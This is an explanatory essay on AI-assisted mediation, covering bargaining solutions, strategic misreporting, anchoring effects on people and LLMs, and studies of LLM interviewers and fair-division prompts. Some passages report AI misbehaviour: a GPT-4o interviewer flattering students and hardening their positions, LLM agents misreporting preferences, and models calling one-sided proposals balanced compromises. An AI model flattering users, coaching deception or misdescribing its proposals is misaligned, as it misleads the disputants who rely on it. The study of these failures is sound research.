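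Babaioff and colleagues find that a mediator can achieve any two of truthfulness, fairness and the full gains from trade, but not always all three. In one example, a seller has no use for an item, and the buyer's private value for it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Giving the item away realises every possible gain but leaves the seller with nothing. A price of 0.2 gives the seller 0.16 on average, out of a maximum of 0.25, and the buyer 0.32, out of a maximum of 0.5. Both get the same share of their maximum, 64%, as the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution requires, and together they get 96% of the largest possible total.

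Equal gains would need a price of one-third and would capture 89% of the achievable gains, so the egalitarian standard loses far less here than when the buyer's value could be as high as a million. When both sides have private values, Babaioff and colleagues use a weighted coin toss to decide who makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and equal fractions still preserve at least half of the achievable gains. This favours the Kalai-Smorodinsky standard, but the fractions are equal only on average, before anyone knows their own value, so the result in a particular dispute may be very lopsided.

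### What a confidential mediator changes

Ben's best lie requires him to know Ana's weights almost exactly. If he reports 69 for the contracts, the Nash solution gives him a true score of 65.3. If he reports 71, the mediator decides that he wants the contracts more than she does and gives her the software, and his score falls to 22.8.

An AI mediator that interviews the partners separately can keep Ana's weights from Ben. Suppose Ben is considering reporting 65 and 35 but isn't sure whether Ana gave the contracts 70 points or 60. If she gave them 70, he gains 3.7 points by lying. If she gave them 60, he gets 26.4 points by lying instead of the 57.5 he would get by telling the truth. He should prefer the truth to this lie if he thinks the chance that she gave the contracts 60 is above about 11%.

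A smaller lie would be safer, though, and business partners often have a good idea of what the other wants. The drafts can also reveal Ana's preferences. If Ben can revise his form and see a new proposal each time, he will soon find the point at which the proposal gives the software to the other partner. The mediator should collect both forms before it shows anyone a draft, and be wary of later corrections.

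Confidentiality doesn't give people a reason to be honest, either. *When is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?* (Fey and Ramsay, 2010) studies a go-between who learns about a conflict only from the two sides. In its example, one country makes a final demand for territory, and the other can accept it or fight. War would hurt the second country either a little or a lot, with equal probability, and only that country knows which. The first country does best on average by making a large demand, even though this brings a 50% chance of war.

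If a mediator passes on what the second country says about how much it would suffer in a war, a country that would suffer badly will claim that it wouldn't, to get a better offer. If the mediator keeps the answer to itself, the country has no reason to lie, but the first country learns nothing and makes the same demand. Fey and Ramsay prove that, in a large class of such conflicts, mediation can't lead to any equilibrium outcome that the two sides couldn't have reached by talking directly, whatever the mediator's preferences are and however it arranges the private meetings.

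An AI that drafts terms faces much the same problem. Even if it never repeats Ben's answers, he has a reason to shade them if they affect the draft. But the theorem is about a mediator that carries information between parties who then bargain as before. A mediator that decides which terms the parties vote on changes the bargaining itself and may do better, up to the limits Myerson and Satterthwaite found. Fey and Ramsay also assume that each side's secret, such as its cost of fighting, directly affects only its own payoff. They point out that results differ when the secret is about who would win. Many legal disputes involve this second kind of secret, since a document hidden in one party's files can change what both should expect from a judge.

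A mediator can also help if it knows something the parties haven't told it. Fey and Ramsay give the example of Robert Gates, who visited India and Pakistan during their 1990 crisis with American intelligence and war-gaming results that suggested a war would benefit neither. Fey and Ramsay analysed disputes between states from 1937 to 1985 and found that go-betweens without independent knowledge had no significant effect on whether a dispute ended.

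For an AI mediator, the equivalent is a large file of documents that it can read quickly. Ben can say anything about how much he likes the contracts, but the company's accounts show what they earn. In the model in *Mediated Disclosure* (2026), a party can give the mediator proof of its claims, and the mediator decides how much the other side learns. A party can do better this way than by showing any of its evidence directly to the other side. For example, Ben might prove to the mediator that he has another buyer for the software without Ana finding out who it is.

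The timing of consent also matters. *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (2026) finds that, in its model, a mediator can never get people to reveal everything once they know their private information. It also considers people who decide, before they know that information, whether to give a mediator or an algorithm access to their data, so that nobody has to be asked later. Ana and Ben could have agreed to such access in their partnership agreement, when neither knew who would benefit from hiding something. The access would cover records such as accounts and messages, but not their feelings about the contracts.

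Sometimes the parties don't yet know what a settlement is worth to them. *Shuttle Diplomacy* (Gottardi and Mezzetti, 2024) models a mediator who goes back and forth between the parties, helps each to discover its own value privately and gradually, and proposes terms. The paper finds that this can always lead to an efficient settlement, which a single-round procedure can't. The result depends on the mediator controlling what each party learns and when, so it wouldn't apply to Ben, who knows his own weights from the start.

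All of this assumes the parties trust the mediator to keep their secrets. *NDAI Agreements* (2025) proposes running AI agents inside secure hardware, with cryptographic guarantees, so that people can share sensitive information without relying on a promise. That could reassure Ana that Ben won't see her form, but the hardware can't check whether what she wrote is true.

In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), LLM agents traded two resources in 30 simulated markets, either by talking directly or by voting on a mediator's proposal. When the mediator had complete information about the agents' values, it came close to the largest possible total gain. When it had little or only rough information, the agents did better by talking to each other. The researchers supplied the mediator's information, so it could be incomplete but not false.

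People may also start to ask an AI how to fill in the form. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) gave LLM agents full information about everyone's preferences and used a central procedure to match them with partners. Some agents misreported what they wanted. Under one procedure, the Boston mechanism, those agents got better partners. Under a more complicated one, they often got worse partners, even when a well-chosen lie should have worked. An AI adviser might therefore encourage Ben to lie and suggest a lie that backfires, especially if it has to guess Ana's weights.

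Experiments with human disputants and LLM mediators have so far produced little evidence about honesty. Yang and Nyarko cite mixed evidence on whether people reveal more to a machine than to a person. Their own study held its interviews after the price was fixed and measured satisfaction, not truthfulness. Hale and Gratch paid participants a bonus for achieving the goals they had said were most important, to encourage them to stick to those goals. But a participant who expected to win the refund could have earned a larger bonus by exaggerating how much it mattered.

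## How opening demands pull the outcome

An opening demand can change a settlement even if nobody believes it. When the designer asks her client for 10,000, he knows she would take less, so the demand doesn't mislead him as a false court value would. But it can still affect the mediator's proposal, because some rules use demands directly. Other rules don't need them, but a mediator who hears them may form a biased estimate of what the parties want or what a court would award.

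Suppose she demands 10,000 and the client offers 2,000. A mediator that splits the difference will propose 6,000. If she had demanded 11,000, it would have proposed 6,500, so she gets half of whatever she adds. But if she demands 14,000, it will propose 8,000, which he will refuse because court would cost him only 7,000. He can answer a high demand by lowering his offer, but he is unlikely to go below zero, while her demand has no upper limit. If he offers nothing, a demand just under 14,000 leads to a proposal just under 7,000, which gives her almost the whole benefit of settling.

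The Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions give 5,500 whatever the two sides demand, because they depend only on what each party gains over going to court. This protects the client only if the mediator estimates the court outcome correctly. If her demand raises the mediator's estimate of the judgment from 6,000 to 7,000, all three solutions rise to 6,500, which is what splitting the difference would give after a demand of 11,000.

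### An extreme option that is really available

A party can also move the Kalai-Smorodinsky deal by adding an extreme option, as long as the option is feasible. Suppose Ben proposes to keep the whole business and hire Ana as a consultant, on terms worth 30 points to her and 95 to him. Ana expects 30 points from court anyway, so she has no reason to accept. But adding this option to the possible deals raises Ben's ideal payoff from 82.9 to 95, and his largest possible gain from 72.9 to 85.

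If the partners can mix this deal with the one at (70, 60), the frontier between them is the line u₂ = 121.25 − 0.875u₁. Both partners get the same fraction t of their ideal gains where

10 + 85t = 121.25 − 0.875(30 + 65t).

This gives t ≈ 0.60, and the deal moves from (71.7, 56.7) to (68.9, 60.9). Ben gains 4.2 points because of an option that makes up less than 3% of the final mixture.

The Nash deal stays at (70, 60), because no mixture with the new option has a larger product of gains. The egalitarian deal stays at (73.3, 53.3), because the option doesn't change that part of the frontier. Merely demanding the whole business wouldn't have moved the Kalai-Smorodinsky deal, since ideal payoffs include only deals that leave the other party no worse off than in court. A mediator using the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution should therefore check that Ben could carry out his proposal before letting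 it change his ideal payoff.

### How far a first number pulls people

An anchor is a first number that pulls later judgments towards it. In a classic demonstration, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They then asked people whether African countries made up more or less than that percentage of the United Nations' members, and what the percentage was. People who saw 10 estimated 25%, and those who saw 65 estimated 45%. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* combines 2,601 results on anchoring and finds that high anchors raise judgments by about 0.8 standard deviations compared with low ones. The effect shrinks or disappears when the anchor is a random number or when people have an incentive to be accurate.

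Opening demands aren't random, so people have some reason to take them seriously. *First offers as anchors* (Galinsky and Mussweiler, 2001) reports three experiments in which whoever made the first offer, buyer or seller, got the better price. The advantage disappeared when the other negotiator focused on the opener's alternatives or limit, or on their own target.

Orr and Guthrie (2006), in *Anchoring, Information, Expertise, and Negotiation*, combined 19 results from simulated negotiations and found a correlation of 0.497 between the opening number and the outcome. They take this to mean that each extra dollar in the opening offer moves the final price by about 50 cents, which is also what a party would gain from a mediator that splits the difference. The conversion is rough, because a correlation equals the change in price per dollar only if opening offers and final prices vary by the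 same amount. The correlation was 0.37 among experienced negotiators. It was 0.38 when negotiators knew something about the other side's position and 0.54 when they had little information, although the margins of error overlap.

*The power and peril of first offers in negotiations* (Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger analysis, covering 90 studies and 16,334 people. It finds an even higher correlation, 0.62, between first offers and agreements. Part of this probably reflects journals' preference for positive results. After correcting for that, the correlation is still at least 0.37, but the advantage of simply going first may vanish, so the offer's ambition seems to be what matters.

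The correlation was 0.67 when the parties were dividing a fixed amount and 0.42 when they could also find joint gains. So an extreme opening should shift the outcome less in a dispute like Ana and Ben's than in the designer's. But almost all the evidence comes from laboratory and classroom exercises in which people met only once.

Ambitious offers can also make a deal harder to reach. In one of two new experiments in the same paper, 1,052 people played a buyer who could pay at most $25 million for a factory. They saw an opening price of $21, $26, $31 or $36 million. Higher openings drew higher counteroffers, but they also made buyers angrier and more pessimistic about reaching a deal. Across the earlier studies, ambitious offers led to more failed negotiations. A mediator who collects demands in private can spare the parties some of this anger, but that also makes an extreme demand safer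 to try.

### Judges, jurors and arbitrators

Judges and jurors resemble a mediator more closely than negotiators do, because they gain nothing from a high or a low figure. Demands pull them too. Orr and Guthrie describe a study in which John Malouff and Nicola Schutte gave mock jurors the same injury case and changed only the sum that the plaintiff's lawyer requested:

| Request | Average award (rounded) | Award as a share of the request |
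|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $90,000 | 90% |
| $300,000 | $188,000 | 63% |
| $500,000 | $283,000 | 57% |
| $700,000 | $422,000 | 60% |

Between the lowest and highest requests, each extra dollar requested added about 55 cents to the award. The jurors were not told to split the difference, but asking for more raised the award about as much as it would with a mediator that proposes the midpoint.

A settlement demand also influenced professional judges, even though the rules of evidence required them to disregard it. Andrew Wistrich, Guthrie and Jeffrey Rachlinski told one group of trial judges that a plaintiff had demanded $10 million at a failed settlement conference, and told another group only that the plaintiff wanted a lot of money. The demand raised the median award from $700,000 to $1 million, and the average from $808,000 to $2.21 million.

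*Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, describes an experiment in which German judges gave sentences almost eight months longer when the prosecutor demanded 34 months instead of 12. The judges knew that a computer science student was playing the prosecutor. It is sometimes reasonable to follow a demand because the person making it may know something, but that can't explain this result.

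*Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, by Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, combined the results of many such studies. According to a summary by Palo Alto University, the average effect was 0.58 standard deviations in studies that included a group with no anchor and 0.91 in those that didn't. The researchers found some signs of publication bias here too.

Arbitrators may be better at discounting extreme positions. In the 1980s, Max Bazerman and Henry Farber asked practising arbitrators to decide 25 hypothetical cases that varied in their facts and in the two sides' offers. The awards reflected both, but the arbitrators relied less on the offers and more on the facts when the offers were far apart, which made extreme demands partly self-defeating.

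Farber pointed out that an award halfway between two offers doesn't prove that the arbitrator split the difference. If both sides expect roughly the same award and place their offers on either side of it, a decision based entirely on the facts will also land near the middle.

### Final-offer arbitration

Final-offer arbitration addresses the problem by ruling out compromise. Each side submits a number, and the arbitrator must choose one of the two. The economist Carl Stevens proposed the method in 1966 for labour disputes, and Major League Baseball uses it to settle players' salaries.

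To see how it restrains demands, suppose the designer and her client agree to binding arbitration. Both think that the payment the arbitrator considers fair is equally likely to be anything from 3,000 to 8,000. The arbitrator will pick whichever number is closer to that payment, so the designer wins if it lies above the midpoint of her demand and the client's offer. If he offers 3,000 and she demands D, where D is between 3,000 and 13,000, her average award is

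3,000 + (D − 3,000)(13,000 − D)/10,000.

Her average is highest, at 5,500, when D is 8,000. If she demands 10,000, it falls to 5,100 because she loses more often. If she demands 13,000 or more, she is certain to lose and gets 3,000. By the same reasoning, the client's best offer is 3,000 if she demands 8,000.

So an outrageous demand no longer helps the party making it, but the two offers are still as far apart as the lowest and highest payments that the arbitrator might consider fair. Supporters of final-offer arbitration hope that the risk of losing outright will persuade people to settle beforehand. In a 1992 experiment, Orley Ashenfelter, Janet Currie, Farber and Matthew Spiegel compared it with ordinary arbitration, keeping the uncertainty about the arbitrator's view the same. Pairs failed to settle at least as often under final-offer arbitration.

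A mediator could borrow the idea by proposing whichever final offer is closer to its own assessment, but in the designer's dispute one side would reject either proposal. The client would rather go to court than pay 8,000, and the designer would rather go to court than accept 3,000. The method therefore works only if the parties agree in advance to be bound, which turns the mediator into an arbitrator. The arbitrator must also assess the case independently of the offers. If a high demand raises the figure the arbitrator considers fair, a party can again gain by demanding more.

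### Language models as negotiators

LLMs also tend to settle near the first offer when they negotiate. Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, had Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro each play both buyer and seller in 100 games. The item cost the seller between 20 and 40 and was worth between 60 and 80 to the buyer. With prices expressed as a fraction of the distance between the seller's cost and the buyer's value, the correlation between the first proposal and the final price was about 0.78 for Claude and 0.91 for Gemini. It remained high when the researchers varied the randomness of the models' answers, ranging from 0.71 to 0.90 for Claude and staying at 0.90 or above for Gemini.

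These correlations may exaggerate the effect of the first proposal. Sellers chose their own opening prices, often 50 regardless of what the item had cost them. Suppose every seller opened at 50 and every pair settled at 48. Each price is measured as a fraction of a range that changes from game to game, so the two fractions would rise and fall together. Their correlation would be close to 1, even though the opening price never changed and so could not have caused any differences.

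Experiments that change the opening offer give better evidence. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026) raised a seller's first price for a camera from $520 to $550. The average final price rose by $12.50 when Gemini 1.5 Pro was the buyer, $14.80 with Gemini 1.0 Pro and $5.40 with Gemini 1.5 Flash. That is between 18 and 49 cents for each extra dollar, and the two Pro models responded about as strongly as Orr and Guthrie estimate people do.

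Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, ran 322 negotiations in each condition, using listings from Craigslist. When they told the seller to open above its target price, the final price rose with all four of the ordinary models they tested. In one negotiation over an apartment, a GPT-4o seller opened at $2,750 instead of $2,550 and got $2,450 instead of $2,150. The final price rose by $300 and the opening price by only $200, so the instruction may also have made the seller tougher later on.

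The researchers then tried two buyers, o1 and QwQ, that developers had trained to reason at length before answering. They also tested what happened when they warned the buyer about the seller's tactic. The table shows how much the high opening cost each buyer, where 1 is the distance between its target price and the highest price the researchers assumed it would accept:

| Buyer | Loss without a warning | Loss with a warning |
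|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| o1 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| QwQ | 0.26 | 0.00 |

QwQ is based on Qwen2.5, so the last two rows suggest that training a model to reason makes it harder to anchor. But o1 did no better than GPT-4o until it received the warning. These models are old, and newer ones may resist anchoring better.

In 32 of the 50 pairs of GPT-4o negotiations that the researchers examined closely, the buyer reported more satisfaction when the seller opened high, although the price was higher. The buyer may have treated the seller's larger concession as a success. A developer who judges a mediator by the parties' satisfaction could therefore miss the effect of anchoring.

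Only some of this applies to a mediator. A buyer may pay a price near the seller's opening because it gives in too easily, even if its view of the item's value hasn't changed. A mediator has no position of its own to give up, so that weakness matters less. The danger is that opening demands will distort its estimates. Ríos and colleagues cite some evidence of this from outside negotiation. Jiaxu Lou and Yifan Sun found that early numbers strongly influenced LLMs' judgments and that asking the models to reason step by step didn't solve the problem.

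ChatGPT's figure of $275,000 in the lease dispute is also a bad sign, because it was exactly half of the landlord's $550,000 demand. If ChatGPT simply halved the demand, it would have given $325,000 had he asked for $650,000. We can't tell from one answer whether it did, but a mediator could have found out by asking again with a different demand.

### Keeping demands out of the estimate

Warning people about anchors isn't enough, since Orr and Guthrie report that anchors still affect those who know about them and that extra effort doesn't help much. They recommend starting from the results of similar cases instead of the details of the current one. The designer's mediator would then look up what courts have awarded for comparable unpaid invoices before reading what she wants.

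A judge can't forget a $10 million demand after hearing it, but a developer can remove the demands from the file before one copy of a model estimates the court outcome. A second copy can then use that estimate to draft a proposal. The developer would have to check the whole file, since demands also appear in old emails and lawyers' letters.

The developer can test whether the opening demand affects the proposal by running the same case many times with a demand of 10,000 and many times with 14,000. If the mediator uses a rule based on gains, the average proposal should be the same in both sets of runs.

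The mediator should still use the demands to set limits on its proposal. The client has shown that he will pay at least 2,000, and the designer has shown that she would accept 10,000, so the mediator has no reason to propose a figure outside that range. But how far the right figure falls below 10,000 depends on the strength of each side's court case, and her demand is poor evidence about either case.

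Opening demands affect the parties even if the mediator ignores them. Orr and Guthrie describe an experiment in which Russell Korobkin and Guthrie asked people whether they would accept a final offer of $12,000 over a defective car. People were more likely to accept if the seller had opened at $2,000 than at $10,000. Similarly, a proposal of 5,500 may seem generous to the designer if her client first offered 2,000, and disappointing if he first offered 5,000. A mediator can reduce this effect by asking each party, before they exchange any numbers, to write down a target and think about how the other would fare in court. Galinsky and Mussweiler found that focusing on either one removed the advantage of making the first offer.

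## Whether a language model can learn preferences and apply a rule

Real disputants often can't give a mediator a clear list of points, as Ana and Ben did, and their settlements include terms, such as an apology or a notice period, that don't divide into tenths. To use any rule more refined than halving, an AI mediator has to interview each party, turn the answers into utilities, search for good deals, apply the rule and explain the result.

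An honest mistake in the early steps affects the deal as much as a lie of the same size. Small mistakes don't change the Nash deal, just as small lies didn't. If everything else is right, the mediator will still propose (70, 60) when its estimate of Ana's 70 points for the contracts is anywhere from 62 to 100.

Both partners lose out if the mediator gets backwards which of them cares more about the contracts. Suppose it sets Ana's weights at 50 for the contracts and 50 for the software, and Ben's at 55 and 45. The Nash solution then gives Ana all of the software and 21% of the contracts. That division is really worth about 45 points to Ana and 32 to Ben, while splitting both assets equally would have given each of them 50.

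### What an interview can find out

Human mediators often skip the private interview. Bergen and Kraus cite a survey of more than 1,000 mediators in which 34% had no substantive contact with the parties before the first session in civil cases, and 61% had none in family cases.

Their own system splits the interview among several copies of GPT-4o. One talks to the party, and another reads the conversation and rates the party on 11 points, including priorities, mood and willingness to cooperate. A third, the critic, checks each message before the party sees it, and a fourth writes a report for a human mediator. In the first study, 38 students prepared for a dispute with two fictional roommates over chores, guests and quiet hours. Twenty talked to the AI and 18 to a professional mediator, for eight to ten minutes.

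The AI read the students more accurately than the human mediators did, with an average error of 0.61 against 0.95. This average gives large errors more weight. If the ratings used the same five-point scales as the study's questionnaires, these errors are about 15% and 24% of the scale's range. The AI's error shrank as the conversation went on.

This is encouraging, but ratings don't provide the utilities that the Nash solution requires. A student who rates both guests and quiet hours a 5 hasn't said how many quiet evenings they would give up for a weekend guest, and the solution depends on that tradeoff. The error figure also covers mood and attitude, so the error for priorities alone could be higher or lower. And because the system talks to one party at a time and has no information about the others, it can't find trades by itself.

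The AI was also too agreeable. About 37% of its messages affirmed something the student had said, compared with 19% of the human mediators' messages, and students often called it "too positive". Afterwards, the students who had talked to the AI rated the three issues slightly more important than before, by 0.20 points on average, while those who had talked to a person rated them 0.36 points less important. Bergen and Kraus interpret this as a sign that the AI's flattery made people hold their positions more firmly, though the two kinds of interview may have differed in other ways.

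If every issue becomes more important to Ana, her form doesn't change, because her points still have to add up to 100. So a mediator that looks only at the form would miss this kind of hardening. It might show up later, when she rejects a proposal she would have accepted before the interview.

The critic had missed the problem because each flattering message looked harmless by itself, and it rejected only 2.6% of them. For a second study with 22 new students, Bergen and Kraus told the AI to affirm less, challenge vague answers, ask how a roommate might see things differently and test whether the student's hopes were realistic. They also made the critic stricter, and it rejected 22.2% of messages. Affirmation fell to 16.8%, slightly below the human rate.

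Students still became more confident about negotiating. Their trust in the mediator rose by 0.41 points, compared with 0.67 in the first study, but the group was so small that the rise could be due to chance. The correction fixed the flattery, but the students' priorities may still have hardened, which the flattery was thought to cause. Bergen and Kraus don't report whether they did.

### Turning comparisons into utilities

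Mediator.ai, founded by Ian Clarke, tries to use an interview to assign a number to every possible deal. It launched on April 20, 2026, according to EarlyTerms' *Mediator AI* (2026), an entry on a website that tracks new products.

In the *Show HN* post, Clarke describes hiring a mediator for a prenuptial agreement eight years earlier. Clarke found the meetings useful but saw no systematic process for producing the final terms. The Nash solution seemed to offer one. However, it needs a utility function from each party, a formula that scores any set of terms, and even experts struggle to write one for a complicated negotiation. Clarke thinks LLMs are bad at producing these scores directly but good at comparing two drafts, and that enough comparisons can replace the formula.

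In a simple dispute, the mediator could learn a party's preferences by asking her to choose between options. Suppose it asks Ana whether she would rather have an extra tenth of the contracts or an extra fifth of the software. She picks the contracts, which are worth 7 points to her against 6 for the software. When the mediator raises the offer of software to a quarter, worth 7.5 points, she switches. From those two answers, the mediator can infer that her weight for the contracts is between 66.7 and 71.4. It can value court on the same scale. If she prefers court to 40% of the contracts but prefers 45% of the contracts to court, then court is worth between 28 and 31.5 points to her.

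Mediator.ai interviews each party and then uses what it has learned to judge the drafts, rather than asking the parties to make every comparison. This saves them a lot of work, but the utilities are then the LLM's guess at what Ana would choose, and she may never see the choices it made for her. A commenter on the post raised the related problem that people's real preferences can differ from the ones they state.

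Choices between guaranteed outcomes also don't reveal attitudes to risk. If Ben's utility were the square root of his gain instead of the gain itself, he would rank the drafts in the same order, but the Nash deal would be different. To tell the two cases apart, the mediator has to ask about gambles, such as a sure share of the software against a coin toss for all of it, or else assume that each party treats its points as Ana and Ben do.

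Another way to get numbers from comparisons comes from chess ratings. The more often one player beats another, the larger the gap between their ratings, and a program can treat drafts in the same way by asking an LLM about each pair many times. If p is the share of the time that it prefers draft A to draft B, a common formula for the gap is

u(A) − u(B) = ln(p/(1 − p)).

A draft that wins 90% of the time is then 2.2 units ahead, and one that wins 73% of the time is 1 unit ahead.

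The LLM's consistency may depend on how clearly Ana spoke rather than how much she cares. If she was clear about everything, all her estimated gaps grow by the same factor, which affects only the egalitarian solution. If she was clear about the contracts but vague about the software, the estimate exaggerates her preference for the contracts, and none of the three solutions protects against that in general.

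### Searching for the best draft

Ana and Ben's deals fit on a graph, so the mediator can calculate the best one. But a contract with ten issues and five options for each has almost 9.8 million possible versions, and free text allows unlimited versions. Clarke searches for good drafts with a genetic algorithm, a method loosely modelled on evolution. It starts with a set of drafts, scores them, keeps the better ones, and combines and alters these to make the next set. Mediator.ai scores drafts by the parties' inferred preferences and looks for one with a high Nash product.

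Such a search can stop at a draft that no small change improves, even when a very different draft would be better for both sides. The developer can check for this by running the search from several different starting drafts.

Searching also magnifies errors in the estimates. Suppose 1,000 drafts are equally good for Ana, but the mediator's estimates of their value are typically off by about 5 points in either direction. The draft that looks best will be overrated by about 16 points, because the search picks the largest overestimate. A mediator should therefore show the parties its best few drafts and ask them to compare these directly, without relying on the scores.

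A program that compares only the products can favor an outcome that hurts both parties. If Ana and Ben threw away the whole business, she would be 30 points worse off than in court and he would be 10 points worse off. Multiplying −30 by −10 gives 300, which is more than the product for (33, 81), a deal that both would accept. The program has to exclude every deal that leaves someone worse off than at the disagreement point before it multiplies.

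Mediator.ai's own example shows why parties might doubt a result even if the calculation is right. The fictional Maya and Daniel co-own a bakery. She wants 70%, and he wants to keep their original equal split. The service proposes 60% for her and 40% for him, with terms that let him earn his way back to half. Several commenters thought it had just split the difference. Another replied that the route back to equal shares mattered more than the starting figure.

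The proposal alone can't show who is right, but rerunning the case with Maya demanding 80% could. If the proposal then moved to 65%, the service would be splitting the difference.

Clarke's post reports no measurements of the service's performance. The most useful measurement would be how often the LLM's comparisons match the parties' own choices, since every later step depends on those comparisons.

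### Using directions instead of utilities

A mediator can avoid estimating utilities by using the method in *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities*, which needs only each party's favourite deal and preferred direction of change. The paper calls the source of these directions a "direction oracle".

Let x be the current deal, described by the share of each asset that goes to Ana. Let r₁ and r₂ be its distances from Ana's and Ben's favourite deals, and let g₁ and g₂ be arrows of length 1 that point in the directions they prefer. The next deal is

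x + α(r₁g₁ + r₂g₂),

where α sets the size of the step and shrinks from round to round. Each party pulls the deal its own way, and pulls harder the further the deal is from its favourite. The process stops where the pulls cancel out.

The distances are essential. Suppose two people are choosing a point between 0 and 1, and one wants 0 while the other wants 1. If both always pulled equally hard, their pulls would cancel everywhere, and a process that started at 0.2 would stay there. With the distances included, the person who wants 1 pulls four times as hard at 0.2, and the process moves to the midpoint.

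For Ana and Ben, the favourite deals are the whole business for her and the whole business for him. If the steps are 1, ½ and ⅓, and the shares can't go below zero or above one, the method moves from an even split to the Nash deal in three rounds:

| Round | Ana's share of the contracts | Ana's share of the software | Points (Ana, Ben) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% | (50, 50) |
| 1 | 76% | 19% | (58.7, 58.3) |
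| 2 | 93% | 3% | (66.0, 60.9) |
| 3 | 100% | 0% | (70, 60) |

The paper proves that wherever the process stops, no small change could make everyone better off, and that under slightly stronger conditions the deal is efficient. It also proves that the method treats the parties symmetrically and that, if there is only one possible stopping point, it satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives. The result stays the same under any change to a party's utilities that preserves the order of its preferences, which is a stronger property than scale invariance. For example, it doesn't matter whether Ben's utility is his gain or its square root.

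In a simulation with ten agents choosing positions on a plane, the researchers squared the costs of half the agents while keeping their preferences in the same order. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions shifted sharply in favour of those agents, but the new method's result didn't change.

The proof that the process always reaches a stopping point needs strong assumptions. Each party's losses must grow faster and faster as the deal moves away from its favourite, and the efficient deals must lie inside the range of possible deals, not on its edge. Ana and Ben's dispute breaks both conditions, because their points rise linearly and every efficient deal gives one of them all of an asset. The method happens to work for them, but the proof doesn't cover their case.

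The formula also leaves out the disagreement point, which is a more serious limit for a mediator. If court were worth 80 points to Ana, the method would still give her 70, and she would leave. The mediator would have to check separately that both parties prefer the proposal to court.

The method also needs a way to measure distance between deals. If one party's favourite payment is $1,000 and the other's is $9,000, the midpoint is $5,000 when the mediator measures distance in dollars, but $3,000 when it measures by percentage change. The Nash solution doesn't depend on this choice. When the deal is a single payment, the method splits the difference between the two favourites, so a party can shift the result by naming a more extreme favourite.

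In practice, the mediator can work out the directions by proposing small changes and asking each party to answer yes, no or "indifferent". The researchers tested this with ten simulated investors sharing a fund of 5 to 50 stocks, and allowed between one and 10,000 questions per investor in each round. More questions brought the result closer to what exact directions would give, and funds with more stocks needed more questions. Even a few questions usually led to some progress. No person would answer thousands of questions, so a mediator using this method on a complicated contract would probably need an LLM to answer for the parties, as Mediator.ai does.

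### What models do when asked to be fair

A developer could simply give an LLM the parties' preferences and ask it for a fair division. Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026) tested three models from 2024 this way in *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*. The models allocated indivisible goods among two to ten people, given the points each person assigned to each good. The models had to answer without showing any reasoning.

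The researchers compared the total points with the largest total possible. They also used a standard measure of envy, which compares each person's own goods with someone else's after removing one item from the other pile. A score of 100% means that nobody would then prefer the other pile. A score of 35% means that the most envious person had goods worth only 35% as much to them as the reduced pile. The averages were:

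| | Share of the largest total | Envy measure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92% | 35% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% | 36% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 94% | 17% |
| Program that maximises the Nash product | 86% | 100% |

The program was certain to score perfectly on envy, because maximising the Nash product always passes this test. Its total was lower as a result. The models reached higher totals but with more envy, although they were prompted to be fair, with no mention of the total.

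The test made this tendency especially harmful by giving people different numbers of points to spend. In the standard setting, one person could have more than twice as many as another. When the researchers widened the gap, the models' envy scores fell quickly while their totals stayed high. Giving Ana the whole business because her points add up to 300 is the same mistake. The mediator can remove the most obvious form of the problem by making everyone's points add up to the same number before giving them to the model.

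The models did much better on 4,835 real cases from Spliddit, a website that divides goods by maximising the Nash product. Each Spliddit user spreads 1,000 points over the goods, so all users' valuations have the same total. This can't fully explain the improvement, because the models also did better on these cases than on artificial ones with equal totals.

The models behaved much the same whether a sentence of context described the task as dividing heirlooms among siblings or machines among teams. The layout of the numbers mattered more, as Claude and Gemini produced higher totals when the prompt listed everyone's points for one item at a time, perhaps because that made it easier to see who valued each item most.

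Cookson and colleagues also tried to steer the models towards the envy standard. Defining it in the prompt as a criterion of fairness helped, but the scores still fell as the gap between people's totals widened. The researchers then presented the same definition as a pure mathematics problem, with no mention of fairness or dividing goods. GPT-4o's and Gemini's scores held steady, while Claude still favoured the total. So the word "fair" seems to have led two of the three models to apply ideas that competed with the definition.

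Hosseini and Khanna found that models rarely minimised inequality when devising a division, which supports the same conclusion, although they relied mainly on ten hand-made cases while Cookson and colleagues generated tens of thousands. Newer models can do more arithmetic in one step than these could, but that wouldn't settle what "fair" means. The newer models that Han and colleagues tested in 2026 still changed their standard of fairness with the wording of the question.

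For this step, a mediator is better off using an ordinary program than the LLM. Once the utilities are recorded, the program can quickly find the Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky deal, and it will give the same answer every time. Cookson and colleagues suggest a similar division of labour, in which the LLM flags things such as goods that are only useful together or a likely mistake in someone's points, and a conventional algorithm makes the allocation. The LLM's own fairness judgments could still affect the deal if it fills gaps in the interview or chooses which drafts the program compares.

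### Explaining the proposal

An LLM can write a fluent explanation for almost any division, even if the explanation doesn't match how it reached that division. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) show that the word "compromise" can be misleading. They gave five small and medium-sized models two opposing roles in the same prompt, such as buyer and seller, with equal authority and no rule for resolving conflicts. Another LLM then scored how far each answer leaned towards either role.

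When the researchers asked directly whether the two roles were compatible, the models mentioned a conflict 96% of the time. When they gave the models an ordinary task, half of the answers didn't mention any conflict. About 45% of the answers took one side and 30% were compromises, but 35% of the compromises leaned towards one role. Compromises between the buyer and the seller were the most lopsided, with 62% favouring the buyer.

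A proposal that leans toward one party can be fair. Bargaining theory gives no special standing to the middle of a scale of opinions, and a good proposal may well favour the party with the better alternative. The danger is that the seller reads "a balanced compromise" and cannot find out that the model tends to favour buyers. Lee and colleagues tested conflicting instructions rather than real disputants, and larger models may behave differently.

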